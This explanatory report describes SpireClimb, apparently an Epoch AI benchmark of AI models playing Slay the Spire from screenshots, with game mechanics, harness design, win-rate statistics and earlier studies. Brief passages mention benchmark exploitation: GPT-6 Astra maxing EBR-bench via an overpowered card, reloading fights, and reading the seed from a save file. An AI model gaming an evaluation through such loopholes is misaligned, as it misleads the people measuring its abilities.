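# SpireClimb: Epoch AI's test of how well AI models play Slay the Spire

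## How Slay the Spire works and what makes it hard

SpireClimb tests how well general-purpose AI models play *Slay the Spire*, a single-player deck-building video game, and its sequel. The research group Epoch AI released it on 14 October 2026. The models play roughly as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports that the best models win more than 90% of their attempts at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Months earlier, leading models could barely win at all.

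Mega Crit, a small studio in Seattle, began selling the original *Slay the Spire* in unfinished form ("early access") in November 2017 and released the finished game in January 2019. *Slay the Spire 2* entered early access on 5 March 2026 and is still in it, so its cards and enemies change from one version to the next. The two games share most of their rules, and the description below applies to both unless it names one.

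### A run from the first floor to the last

A run is one complete attempt at the game. The player first chooses a character, and each character has a different starting deck and a different pool of cards to find later. The Ironclad, a warrior who appears in both games, starts with 80 hit points and ten weak cards: five Strikes, four Defends and one Bash. He also carries a relic (an object with a permanent effect) that heals 6 hit points after every fight.

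From there the player climbs through three acts. Each act is a branching map of rooms, one room to a floor, with a boss at the top, and the player picks a path upward. Many rooms hold ordinary fights. Elite enemies are much more dangerous but drop relics, so a route with several elites strengthens a character only if it is already strong enough to survive them. Shops sell cards, relics and single-use potions, and for a fee they also remove a card from the deck. Treasure rooms hold relics. Events offer trades, such as hit points for gold or a card. At a rest site the player normally either recovers hit points or upgrades a card, a hard choice because damage carries over from one fight to the next.

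After most fights, the game offers a few cards, usually three, and the player may add one to the deck or take none. In this way, the player turns ten weak cards into a deck that can beat the last boss. The sequel adds variety by choosing at random between two versions of each act and by starting each act with an offer of relics from a being called an Ancient.

A full run is about 50 floors long, according to *AlphaDefect*, a paper by Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026) on a program they trained to play only the sequel. If the character's hit points reach zero on any floor, the run ends, and the next one begins on the first floor with the starting deck.

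### One turn of a fight

Each turn the player draws five cards and receives three energy to play them with. Attack cards deal damage. Many skill cards give block, which absorbs damage from the enemies' next move and then expires. Power cards have effects that last for the rest of the fight. At the end of the turn the leftover cards go to a discard pile, and when the draw pile runs out the game shuffles the discards into a new draw pile.

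Before the player acts each turn, every enemy displays its intent, an icon showing what it will do that turn, along with the exact damage if it will attack. Mega Crit added intents during development because playtesters could not tell when a card was worth playing. As a result, most turns are small puzzles in which the player can see the important numbers.

Suppose the Ironclad meets a Jaw Worm, a common first opponent in the original, with 42 hit points and an intent to attack for 11. His hand is two Strikes, two Defends and Bash. A Strike costs 1 energy and deals 6 damage. A Defend costs 1 and gives 5 block. Bash costs 2, deals 8 damage and makes its target Vulnerable, so that for the rest of this turn and all of the next one attacks do 50% more damage to it. Three energy allows these plays, among others:

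| Cards, in the order played | Damage dealt | Hit points the Ironclad loses | Jaw Worm's hit points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bash, Strike | 8 + 9 = 17 | 11 | 25 |
| Strike, Bash | 6 + 8 = 14 | 11 | 28 |
| Strike, Strike, Defend | 12 | 6 | 30 |
| Bash, Defend | 8 | 6 | 34 |
| Strike, Defend, Defend | 6 | 1 | 36 |

Playing Bash and then Strike is better than defending twice, though defending looks safer. The draw pile holds exactly five cards, so the player knows the next hand will be three Strikes and two Defends. Bash and then Strike leave the Jaw Worm Vulnerable with 25 hit points, so the three Strikes deal 27 damage and kill it on the second turn before it can move again. The player loses 11 hit points in the fight, and the relic restores 6. If the player uses Strike before Bash, the Jaw Worm survives the second turn with 1 hit point.

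The double Defend saves 10 hit points on the first turn. It also leaves the Jaw Worm with 36 hit points and not Vulnerable, so the Ironclad cannot kill it next turn, and its next move may be a bellow that strengthens all its later attacks. This arithmetic is fairly easy, but getting it right again and again is hard. Chen and colleagues count tens to hundreds of such decisions per fight in the sequel, and by the third act the hand, the relics and the enemies all have special rules that change the arithmetic.

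### Why a helpful card can weaken the deck

Suppose the first fight's reward includes Twin Strike, which uses 1 energy and hits twice for 5 damage. It is better than a Strike and will save the Ironclad some hit points in the first act. Adding it also makes the deck one card larger.

With ten cards, the Ironclad sees his whole deck every two turns and has a one in two chance of drawing Bash in his opening hand. With thirty cards, seeing the whole deck takes six turns, and the chance falls to one in six. Each mediocre card he adds makes him draw his best cards less often, so players often skip card rewards, and they pay shops to remove Strikes.

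Late bosses make the problem worse because they require a different sort of deck. A boss with 450 hit points, a fair size for the third act of the original, takes 25 turns to kill with three Strikes a turn, which deal 18 damage, and nobody survives that long without blocking. Demon Form, a power that costs the Ironclad all three energy of a turn, increases the damage of each of his attacks by a further 2 every turn after he plays it. With it, he can kill the same boss in 11 turns, one to play the card and ten of three Strikes each. Demon Form is close to useless against the Jaw Worm, because the Ironclad would spend his whole first turn playing it, take 11 damage and deal none.

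The cards that win early fights are often different from the cards that win the run, so the player has to survive on the first kind while starting to collect the second. Chen and colleagues describe the same tension in the sequel, where taking more cards tends to raise the odds of surviving the next stretch but often lowers the odds of winning the run.

### What the player cannot see

In the sequel, according to Chen and colleagues, the player sees the hand, the board, the map and the contents of the draw pile, but not the pile's order, the coming encounters and rewards, or the random branches in the enemies' behaviour. An enemy's intent shows only its next move. Beyond that, the player can at best know the pattern the enemy tends to follow.

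In the worked turn above, this hardly mattered because only five cards remained in the pile and the player would draw all of them. With fifteen cards in the pile, the player would know only the odds of drawing each one. The map also leaves out information. It shows that there is a fight two floors up but not which fight, so the player decides whether to rest or upgrade a card without knowing what the hit points will be needed for.

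All of this randomness comes from a single number, the seed. The same seed and the same actions reproduce the same run, so two players can be given the same maps and offers. In the original game, a player who quits mid-fight and then continues goes back to the start of that fight with the same random outcomes, and therefore knows which cards the first turns will bring. Players call this loophole save and load. It makes winning easier, so win rates with and without it are not directly comparable.

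### Ascension levels

Both games let the player raise the difficulty through Ascension levels. Each level adds a handicap and keeps all the earlier ones. Level 0 is the base difficulty and has no handicaps.

The original has 20 levels. Several of them strengthen the enemies, first with harder attacks, then with more hit points and finally with more dangerous patterns of moves. Others make the player start each run wounded and with lower maximum hit points, heal less after bosses, carry one fewer potion, pay more in shops and get worse results from events. Level 10 adds a curse to the starting deck, a card that the player can neither play nor remove. Level 20 ends the third act with two bosses in a row instead of one.

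No single handicap looks terrible, but they add up, as the Jaw Worm fight shows. At base difficulty the Jaw Worm has 40 to 44 hit points. Bash, Strike and then three more Strikes deal exactly 44, so from that opening hand the Ironclad always kills it on the second turn. At Ascension 20 it has 42 to 46 hit points and attacks for 12. The curse also brings the Ironclad's deck to eleven cards, so after the same opening hand he draws five of the six cards left. Half the time the card he misses is a Strike, which leaves him with too few to kill it that turn. Together, the curse and the extra hit points reduce a certain kill to a 30% chance, in about the easiest fight of the run.

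The sequel's standard mode has 10 Ascension levels. At Ascension 10, as at Ascension 20 in the original, the third act ends with two boss fights in a row, and the player has to win both. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, say the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's. They estimate that top human players win about 95% of runs there, against 85% in the original. A model's score at the hardest setting of one game therefore cannot be compared directly with its score at the hardest setting of the other.

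The sequel's hardest setting may change because Mega Crit is still updating the game. In November 2026, after SpireClimb's release, an update introduced a Dread mode that adds more handicaps to those of Ascension 10.

### The Heart

In the original game, a run normally ends in victory when the player beats the last boss of the third act. But a player who has collected three keys goes on to a short fourth act and its boss, the Heart. To get the keys, the player must give up a turn at a rest site, leave behind a relic from a treasure chest, and beat an elite that is stronger than usual. A player who is going for the Heart therefore reaches the end of the third act a little weaker than one who isn't, and then has more fights to win.

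Some win rates count a run as a win only if the player kills the Heart. At Ascension 20, this is usually called "A20H". 8e9f's *Amber Eye* reports that a program trained only for this game won 90 of 100 A20H runs with the Ironclad. That is a stricter count than 90 wins at plain Ascension 20, so comparisons between players or programs have to start by checking which ending each had to reach.

### What makes the game a demanding test

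The game is hard partly because a run is long. Chen and colleagues count about 800 decisions in a run of the sequel with the Defect, a robot character. About 85% of them are made during fights. The other 120 or so are choices of route, cards, purchases and upgrades, and each affects every later fight. These choices also determine what options the player has later, since only cards the player has taken can turn up in later hands.

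Small differences in skill compound over a run. If a run had 20 fights with the same chance of surviving each, a player with a 95% chance per fight would win roughly 36% of runs, and a player with a 99% chance would win 82%. Real fights are not independent, because a narrow win leaves the character weaker for the next one. Still, this compounding may explain why a modest improvement in play can raise win rates sharply, and why a setting that makes every fight slightly harder can lower them again.

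Luck also plays a large part. Chen and colleagues took 241 runs that their program had lost to the two final bosses at Ascension 10 and had it replay both fights with the same deck and hit points but new random outcomes. The program won both fights from 98 of the 241 positions, or 41%. A single run is therefore weak evidence of a player's skill, and a test needs many runs before its percentages mean much. Because chance outcomes are hidden, a player also can't calculate ahead through a known tree of moves, as chess programs do, and can only calculate over what might happen.

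Players learn only at the end of a run whether their choices were good enough. Hit points give some guidance before then, but they can mislead, since a character may reach the third act in excellent health with a deck that can't kill the enemies there. Chen and colleagues cite figures for another program, which played the Ironclad in the sequel at base difficulty. The third act's boss accounted for 7% of that program's decisions and 59% of its losses. By the time it reached that boss, a bad card taken on the second floor was hundreds of decisions in the past.

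## How SpireClimb has a model play the game

SpireClimb has a model play Slay the Spire through the game's own screen. Mantell and Stewart say the model has to work through a huge tree of decisions, click the right things on the screen, and play for long stretches without help. The score is a win rate, the share of runs that end in victory, so dying with the last boss at 1 hit point counts as a loss, just as dying on the second floor does.

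Mantell and Stewart give results for the original game at its base and hardest difficulties, and for the sequel at its hardest. Their outline omits the number of runs per model, the characters, the seeds, the version of each game and the cost of a run. It also omits the instructions, tools, form of memory, reasoning setting (how long a model may think before it acts) and any limit on time or money.

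GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, won 98% of its runs of the original game at base difficulty. If that figure is a plain share of runs, Epoch ran the model at least 40 times at that setting, because one loss in 39 runs would give 97.4%, which rounds to 97%.

Several of the missing details could change the same model's win rate. Mantell and Stewart do not say whether a win in the original game requires killing the Heart, or whether a model may quit and reload a fight. A model that controls the mouse can reach the game's menu, so it can reload fights unless the instructions forbid it or the harness (the software around the model) prevents it. Mega Crit also keeps changing the sequel, so a score on it applies only to the version played.

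### Playing one card

In computer use, the harness sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with an action, and the harness carries out that action. The loop then repeats with a new screenshot.

Take a fight in the original game between the Ironclad and two slimes. The small slime has 6 hit points left and intends to attack for 5. The medium slime beside it has 30. A Strike deals 6 damage, so a Strike on the small slime kills it and prevents its attack. In a typical harness, playing that card goes like this:

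1. The harness sends the model a picture of the screen, together with the instructions and whatever record of the run it keeps.
2. The model reads the five cards in the hand, the energy counter, the hit points below each slime and the intent above it. It picks the Strike and the small slime.
3. The model replies with a command to click at a particular point, given as a distance in pixels from the left and top edges of the picture. The point should lie on the Strike.
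4. The harness passes the click to the operating system, and the game treats it like a click from a person's mouse. The Strike rises out of the hand, and an arrow now runs from the card to the pointer.
5. The harness sends a second picture, and the model replies with a click on the small slime.
6. The game plays the card. The slime dies, the energy counter falls from 3 to 2, and the four remaining cards slide together to close the gap.
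7. A third picture lets the model check the result before it chooses the next card.

Some harnesses let the model drag a card onto an enemy in one action, press keys, or send several actions in one reply. Key presses would make the original game easier to operate, since the number keys select cards and the E key ends the turn.

A text interface removes most of these steps. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026), language models played the sequel from a written description of the cards, relics, enemy intents and draw pile, with a numbered list of legal moves. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark that includes the original game, uses mods (add-on software that changes a game) to connect the game to the model, which gets a short text summary and has four commands: play a card, end the turn, choose a card reward or skip it. A model in either set-up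 cannot aim at one slime and hit the other.

### Where the loop breaks

The model can misread the screen. If it reads the small slime's 6 hit points as 8, it concludes that a Strike won't kill the slime and may use the energy on a Defend instead. The turn is then worse even if every later click is accurate. Some information also stays hidden until the model points to or opens something. The game shows what a relic does only when the pointer is on its icon, and lists the draw pile only when the player opens it, so a model either uses extra actions to look or relies on what it remembers.

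A model can also misclick. Cards in a large hand overlap, so a click slightly to one side picks up the neighbouring card. A model that notices this in the next picture can put the card back. But if the second click goes wrong and the Strike hits the medium slime, the model can't undo it. The medium slime drops from 30 hit points to 24, and the small one survives and attacks for 5.

A less obvious failure occurs when the harness takes its screenshot while the Strike is still flying across the screen, because the small slime still appears with 6 hit points. The model may then repeat the click as if it had failed. By then the remaining cards have shifted to close the gap, so the second click lands on a different card. A harness can avoid most of these errors by pausing after each action, but a one-second pause adds about 27 minutes to a run of 1,600 actions.

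Ending the turn early is the most damaging mistake in this fight. The End Turn button discards the hand and any unused energy, then both slimes act, and the original game has no undo. A model can end the turn early by accident or because it misread the energy counter as zero.

### How many actions a run takes

Chen and colleagues counted about 800 decisions in a run of the sequel with the Defect, about 680 of them in fights. If the run has 20 fights of five turns each, 100 of those 680 decisions are to end the turn, which takes one click. The other 580 are mostly to play cards, which takes two clicks each. The fights therefore take about 1,260 clicks. The remaining 120 or so decisions often need one click to open something, one to choose and one to leave. At three clicks each, they add 360, for a total of roughly 1,600.

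If the harness lets a model drag a card in one action, the total falls to about 1,000 actions. Reading relics, opening the draw pile and correcting missed clicks all add to that. A run that ends in the first act is much shorter.

In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, language models played the sequel through text and took a median of 395 decisions and 2.2 hours of model time per game, or around 20 seconds a decision. At that pace, 1,600 actions would take about nine hours. Playing from the screen could take much less time than that, because clicking on the slime needs little thought once the model has chosen the card. Amber Eye, the program that 8e9f trained for the original game, takes 30 to 60 minutes per run, even though it considers about 262,000 positions per move. It controls the real game through a mod and doesn't have to read images.

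With this many actions, even rare slips add up. If a model makes an uncorrected slip in one action out of 1,000, a run of 1,600 actions contains 1.6 slips on average, and only about one run in five has none. If the rate is one in 100, the average is 16. Most slips, like the Strike on the wrong slime, lose the model a few hit points, and a strong deck can make up for several.

The length of a run also makes memory a problem. If each picture takes up 1,000 tokens (the small units in which a model processes text and images), 1,600 pictures take up 1.6 million. Resending them all at every step would be slow and expensive, so a harness for this kind of task normally drops old pictures and keeps notes. In the text-based tests of the sequel, each request included the current state, the model's notes on its last four actions and a strategy note of at most 1,200 characters, which the model kept up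 to date. The strategy note has room for the deck plan and a few warnings about the boss, but a model that doesn't record why it is saving a potion may use it in the next hallway fight.

Such choices may affect a model's score a good deal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, using a standard harness that lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% for the same model and benchmark. The two tests may have differed in more than the harness, so the gap is only a hint of how much the harness contributes.

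### Why this game, and why the screen

Mantell and Stewart give two reasons for the test. Video games are one way to measure how well AI handles long, complex tasks. The models also have to operate a computer to play, so a good score may mean that a model is readier for jobs done on a computer. They are right to be cautious about the second reason, since office software rarely resembles a card game. They include the sequel to check how much the models' prior knowledge of the older game helps them.

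SpireClimb is also part of a wider line of work at Epoch AI. Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's two authors, studies how challenging games can be used to evaluate AI, according to his Epoch AI staff page (*Benjamin Ou*). He and Greg Burnham had earlier published Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), which treats learning to play games as a proxy for important capabilities. It discusses EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve when they play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly. SpireClimb also uses a hard game, but its win rate does not measure improvement from one run to the next.

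Slay the Spire also has practical advantages as a test, though they may not have influenced Epoch's choice. The game doesn't advance until the player acts, so a model can take 20 seconds to think without being penalised. Memorising a sequence of moves doesn't help on a new seed, and no human has to judge the result.

A hard game can still have an easy way to win. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts at EBR-bench by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch now bans. Slay the Spire also has powerful combinations, including decks that let the player keep playing cards in a single turn until the enemy dies. But finding one is a normal part of skilled play, and the player still has to survive long enough to collect the pieces.

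Requiring models to use the screen prevents a shortcut that weakens some other tests of computer use. When Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, it found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, a model can replace much of the intended clicking with typed commands and short programs. An unmodified copy of Slay the Spire has no typed command for playing a Strike. A terminal could still help a model, because the original game's save file records the seed, and a player who knows the seed can in principle work out what is coming. Whether SpireClimb's models have a terminal is among the more important details missing from the newsletter.

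Playing this way was very hard for AI until recently. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 agent that played from raw screen images with mouse actions and no game-specific instructions. It cleared 13 floors at base difficulty, about a quarter of a full run.

### Four skills in one number

To win on SpireClimb, a model must plan well, read the screen correctly and click accurately for a thousand actions or more. A high win rate therefore shows that a model is good enough at all of these, but a low one is harder to interpret. A model that plans well but misreads one number in ten could score the same as one that reads perfectly but builds bad decks.

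GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, lost about 2% of its runs at base difficulty, so misreadings and missed clicks could have made it lose at most about 2% of runs there. They may cause more losses at the hardest setting, where a character can survive fewer mistakes. For models that rarely win even at base difficulty, the win rate alone gives no such limit.

This mixture of screen handling and game decisions also makes it harder to compare older and newer models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of that benchmark, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes a task. If the newer model also wins more runs of Slay the Spire, some of the gain may come from handling the screen better and the rest from better decisions about cards. A tester could separate the two by having the same model play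 the same seeds twice, once through the screen and once through text.

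## Win rates at the easiest and hardest settings

At base difficulty, the best models now win the original *Slay the Spire* almost every time. At the hardest setting, Ascension 20, they still lose at least four runs in five. Mantell and Stewart report three exact scores, all for OpenAI models:

| Model | Base difficulty | Hardest setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no exact figure | 20% |
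| Other models tested | no exact figures | almost none |

GPT-6.1 Sol is the newer of the two named models. It costs less than a quarter as much per task as Astra and scores one point lower on an index that combines many tests, according to *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), a 29 September report by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

These scores date from October 2026, and stronger models have come out since, so the table may already understate how well the best models can play. In the 11 November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of ability, compared with 169 for Astra in October.

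### How precise the percentages are

A win rate from a limited number of runs is an estimate of the model's true rate, the rate it would settle at over endlessly many seeds. A model with a true rate of 20% could easily win 14 or 27 of its first 100 runs. Mantell and Stewart give no run counts, so the calculations below assume 100 runs per model at each setting unless otherwise noted.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to work out which true rates fit a result. If a model wins a share p of n runs, the two ends of the interval are

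(p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If testers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

For 20 wins in 100 runs, the formula gives an interval of 13.3% to 28.9%. A model with a true win rate of 13.3% wins 13.3 runs in 100 on average, and about 95% of the time its total falls within 6.7 of that. Twenty wins is at the edge of this range. A lower true rate would make 20 wins even less likely, so the interval starts at 13.3%.

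A simpler formula, which adds and subtracts the same margin around the observed score, fails near 0% and 100%. For Astra's 98%, it gives a range of 95.3% to 100.7%, although a win rate can't exceed 100%. For a model with no wins in 100 runs, it gives exactly 0%, but 100 losses don't prove that the model can never win. The Wilson intervals are 93.0% to 99.4% for Astra and 0% to 3.7% for the model with no wins.

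The next table shows how much the number of runs matters for the top two scores at the hardest setting.

| Runs per model (assumed) | GPT-6.1 Sol, 20% | GPT-6 Astra, 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5–37.3% | 7.3–33.6% |
| 100 | 13.3–28.9% | 10.9–25.5% |
| 400 | 16.4–24.2% | 13.6–21.0% |

The table includes a row for 30 runs because 6 and 5 wins out of 30 also come to 20% and 17% after rounding. If Epoch gave each model 30 runs at the hardest setting, the two models differ by one win.

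With 100 runs each, it is still unclear which model wins more often. If both had a true win rate of 18.5%, their results would still differ by three or more wins in about two tests out of three. The higher score would average nearly 21%, so the "up to 20%" in Ou and Chen's summary may be a point or two too high by chance.

Giving both models the same seeds would make the comparison more precise, because luck with the maps and card offers would affect them more equally. But it would not settle which model is better at the game even in the most favourable case, where GPT-6.1 Sol won all 17 seeds that Astra won and 3 more. The difference would rest on those 3 seeds, and three fair coin flips all land the same way one time in four. With separate seeds, a three-point gap would exceed its 95% margin only after roughly 1,300 runs per model, which would take thousands of hours at several hours a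 run.

The two models are probably about equally good at this setting. Their general scores are also close, as Mantell and Stewart put them one point apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both are clearly ahead of the rest. A model with one win in 100 runs has an interval that ends at 5.4%, well below the 10.9% where Astra's begins.

Error bars can make such results look more certain than they are. Epoch AI says the main charts for its own benchmarks show one standard error on either side of a score, a range that covers the true value only about 68% of the time. If SpireClimb's chart follows that practice, the bar for a 20% score from 100 runs extends from 16% to 24%, about half the width of the 95% interval.

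The interval also covers only chance variation between runs. It treats the harness, the instructions and the choice of characters as fixed, and changing any of them could move a score by more than the interval's width. Outsiders cannot yet examine this because, as *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* points out, Epoch's published data do not link to logs of individual runs.

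### How one model can win 98% and 17%

Astra's win rate fell from 98% at the easiest setting to 17% at the hardest, a drop far too large to be luck. A much smaller drop in its chance of winning each fight could produce this difference, so the result doesn't show that the model can hardly play the harder game.

Suppose, for illustration, that a run contains 15 equally dangerous fights with independent outcomes. The chance of winning the run is then the chance of surviving one fight, raised to the 15th power. A model would have to survive each fight 99.87% of the time to win 98% of runs, but only 88.9% of the time, or about eight fights in nine, to win 17%, as at the hardest setting.

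The change looks larger when measured by the risk of dying in each fight, which rises from about one in 740 to one in nine, a roughly 80-fold increase. The calculation doesn't show why fights become so much deadlier.

The assumption that every fight is equally risky is wrong. *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ* (Fujiwara, 2026) describes a separate study in which recent models played at the highest difficulty and struggled mostly late in the run. Suppose that a model must kill the Heart to win, and that it survives each of 12 earlier fights 98% of the time and each of the last three bosses (the two that end the third act, then the Heart) 60% of the time. It would also win 17% of its runs. The win rate alone can't distinguish this model from one that faces the same risk in every fight.

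In the game's sequel, a program by Chen and colleagues won 76.7% of runs with the Defect at Ascension 10. It reached the first of the two final bosses in 92.8% of runs. It beat that boss in 96.6% of the runs that got there, and the second in 85.6% of the remaining runs. At those rates, 928 of every 1,000 runs reach the first boss, 896 reach the second and 767 win. The second boss caused 55% of all losses.

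These three percentages multiply correctly even though the stages affect one another, because each is calculated only from the runs that survived the stage before. The illustration with 15 fights doesn't account for how fights are related, and a weak deck is weak in every fight. At the extreme, 17% could mean that one run in six produces a deck that beats everything while the other five produce decks that could never reach the end. The survival rate per fight would then not describe either kind of run well.

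Runs are also longer at the hardest setting. Some of the drop in Astra's win rate comes from the second final boss at Ascension 20, and if Epoch required the Heart only at the hardest setting, some also comes from the fourth act.

### The rise over six months

Mantell and Stewart say that win rates at base difficulty rose from near zero to more than 90% in six months. They do not name the earlier models or give their scores. Six months before October was April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview appeared. Those two were at the frontier then, but either may have played this game better or worse than the models Mantell and Stewart have in mind.

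The rise is too large to be explained by chance. A model that won 5 runs in 100 would have an interval ending at about 11%, and Astra's begins at 93%. It is harder to judge the speed of progress from this rise, because a win rate changes unevenly as a player improves.

The 15-fight illustration shows this too. A model that dies in 20% of its dangerous fights wins about 4% of runs. Halving that risk repeatedly raises its win rate to 21%, 46%, 68%, 83% and then 91%. Each halving is the same proportional improvement, but the second and third each add over 20 percentage points, while the last adds 8. An earlier halving, from 40% to 20%, would have raised the win rate only from almost zero to 4%, even though the model would have been getting much further up the Spire.

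So a jump from near zero to over 90% doesn't require a sudden breakthrough. Steady improvement would look similar once models were good enough to finish some runs. The improvement would still have to be fast, since five halvings in six months is about one every five weeks.

The average floor on which a run ends would measure early progress better than win rate does. A model that always died at the last boss would have a win rate of zero, the same as one that always died in the first act.

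### What each setting can still measure

Base difficulty is nearly too easy to distinguish between the best models. Astra wins 98% of its runs there, so a better model can gain at most two percentage points, and showing an improvement to 99% would take about 1,100 runs per model.

The same improvement raises the win rate much more at the hardest setting. In the 15-fight illustration, halving the risk in every fight raises a 98% win rate to 99% and a 17% win rate to 42%. With about 25 runs per model, the gap between 17% and 42% would exceed its 95% margin of error. Future progress among the leading models should therefore show up first at Ascension 20.

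Amber Eye, a program by 8e9f, won 90 of 100 Ironclad runs that had to include the Heart. The Wilson interval for that win rate starts at 82.6%. At least with the Ironclad, then, most seeds are winnable, and impossible runs can't explain the models' losses.

For weaker models, base difficulty is more useful than the hardest setting. The hardest setting can't rank models that win almost none of their runs, since a model that loses 100 runs in a row could plausibly have a true win rate of 3% or 0.1%. Base difficulty can still separate a model that wins 30% of runs from one that wins 60%. It could also help compare costs. If two models both win nearly every run, the cheaper one is more useful, and the price gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra on other tests suggests that the difference in cost could be large.

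Many models could fall between the two settings, with nearly full marks at one and nearly none at the other. Intermediate Ascension levels would help to tell them apart. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* gives an idea of how a fixed player's results change along the way. Its program for the Ironclad, playing the sequel, won this share of runs:

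| Ascension level in the sequel | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 88.3% |
| 8 | 72.3% |
| 9 | 39.3% |
| 10 | 15.6% |

The win rates at the easiest and hardest levels resemble Astra's scores on the original game, and nearly all of the drop comes after level 4. Two programs that both won about 90% of runs at the easiest level and close to zero at the hardest could still have very different win rates at level 8 or 9. The original has 20 levels, so testers have even more settings to choose from.

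A ranking at one setting also may not hold at another. The same work compares this Ironclad program with an earlier version that had less training at Ascension 10. The extra training raised the win rate at that level from 12.4% to 15.6%, over 2,560 games. At base difficulty, the further-trained program won 460 of 512 games, while the earlier version won 479 on the same seeds. Extra training at the hardest setting had apparently made the program slightly worse at the easiest. Language models learn differently, but the ranking of GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra could also change between settings, and their scores at Ascension 20 are too close to show which is better at that level.

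## How the interface and memory change the result

Epoch measured these win rates with its own harness, and the same models could score higher or lower with another. Other researchers have had language models play the two games through text and through the screen, with several kinds of memory. Their results give a rough idea of how much the harness affects performance.

### Early attempts, 2024 and 2025

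These tests are history. The models in them are long out of date, and their scores say little about what current models can do.

Xiao and Yang (2024), in *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers*, studied whether language models could help designers judge how hard an enemy is. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fight single bosses from the first two acts of the original game, always as the Ironclad. A mod turned each fight into text, and the model named one card at a time. With a deck as strong as a human player would have at that point, the models won fewer than 5% of fights. A stronger deck raised their average win rate to 65%.

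They also tried two prompts. One explained the rules and asked for a card, and the other also told the model to analyse the situation and weigh up each playable card before choosing. Over 20 fights per boss, with a defeat counted as zero, GPT-4 finished first-act fights with an average of 23 hit points on the plain prompt and 37 on the longer one. GPT-3.5 went from 9 to 20, nearly matching GPT-4 on the plain prompt. Current models usually reason before they answer, so adding these instructions to a harness can no longer improve results much.

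The study's main finding was that the bosses that hurt GPT-4 most were largely the ones that most often beat human players. The correlation reached 0.87, though each act has only three possible bosses to rank.

*Orak* tested models on runs of the original game from the first floor, at base difficulty and through text. Its four commands cover only fights and card rewards, so fixed rules picked the route and handled events and potions. Every run used the same seed. Runs earned one point per floor cleared and 16.7 per boss beaten, up to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models, averaging 51.9 over three runs and beating the second act's boss in two of them. Human novices averaged 52.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 15 in all three runs, so it probably died to the first act's boss each time.

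The cap of 200 interactions per run may have limited how well the best models did. If playing one card used one interaction, the cap would cover less than a third of the roughly 680 fight decisions that Chen and colleagues counted in a full run of the sequel.

Two of Orak's experiments changed the harness and kept the model the same. In one, GPT-4o reviewed its previous move before choosing the next, and its average score rose by 14 or 17 points, depending on which of the benchmark's two inconsistent sets of figures is right. In the other, models received a screenshot as well as the text. Gemini's score fell from 51.9 to 26.2, Claude's fell from 15 to 9.7, and GPT-4o's stayed the same. Each score comes from three runs, so any of these changes could be due to chance.

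*Stardew Valley*, a farming game that is also part of Orak, gives a clearer result. The text contained only information that was also visible in the screenshots, so the researchers could test each input alone. In 2025, GPT-4o scored 81.4 from text and 0 from screenshots.

The 2025 agent that cleared 13 floors, which Chen and colleagues mention, had only the screen as input. *Rethinking Agent Design*, by Du and colleagues, calls its approach "bottom-up" because the agent built reusable skills from its own trials instead of following a workflow laid out by its designers. Its 13 floors would be 13 points on Orak's scale, only slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score with text, and it had no fixed rules for choosing its route.

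*SAG-Agent* (2025) shows how basic such skills were. Its agent also learned skills for Slay the Spire and linked them in a graph. One of its most rewarding skills, "Ironclad Strike Sequence", consisted of playing Strikes. The agent's test ended in defeat at step 210. Agents of this kind spend much of their effort identifying what is on the screen. *Evolving Pixel-Based Game Agent* (2026) still has a language model check each newly detected object before adding it to a library.

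### AgenticSTS and its five memory stores

A language model remembers a run only through what the harness puts in its next prompt. The simplest method is to add every new state and action to one growing transcript. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, did the opposite. Their agent plays the sequel through text, and for each decision the harness writes a fresh prompt from five stores:

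1. **Instructions.** A fixed text tells the model that it is playing a complete run and how to format its answers.
2. **Current state.** This describes the hand, deck, relics, hit points and enemies, and lists the legal actions for the kind of decision at hand.
3. **Rules.** The harness looks up the relevant cards, relics and enemies in a database of the game, which covers 576 cards and 293 relics.
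4. **Past fights.** After a run, a model summarises what happened and files it by character, Ascension level, act and type of enemy. The entry on an elite called the Soul Nexus warns of a 43-damage hit in later rounds and recommends killing it within three.
5. **Skills.** These are pieces of strategic advice, each with a condition that triggers it. One deals with a boss that uses up the player's attack and skill cards on turns 2, 5, 8 and 11, and tells the model to hold back its most important cards on those turns.

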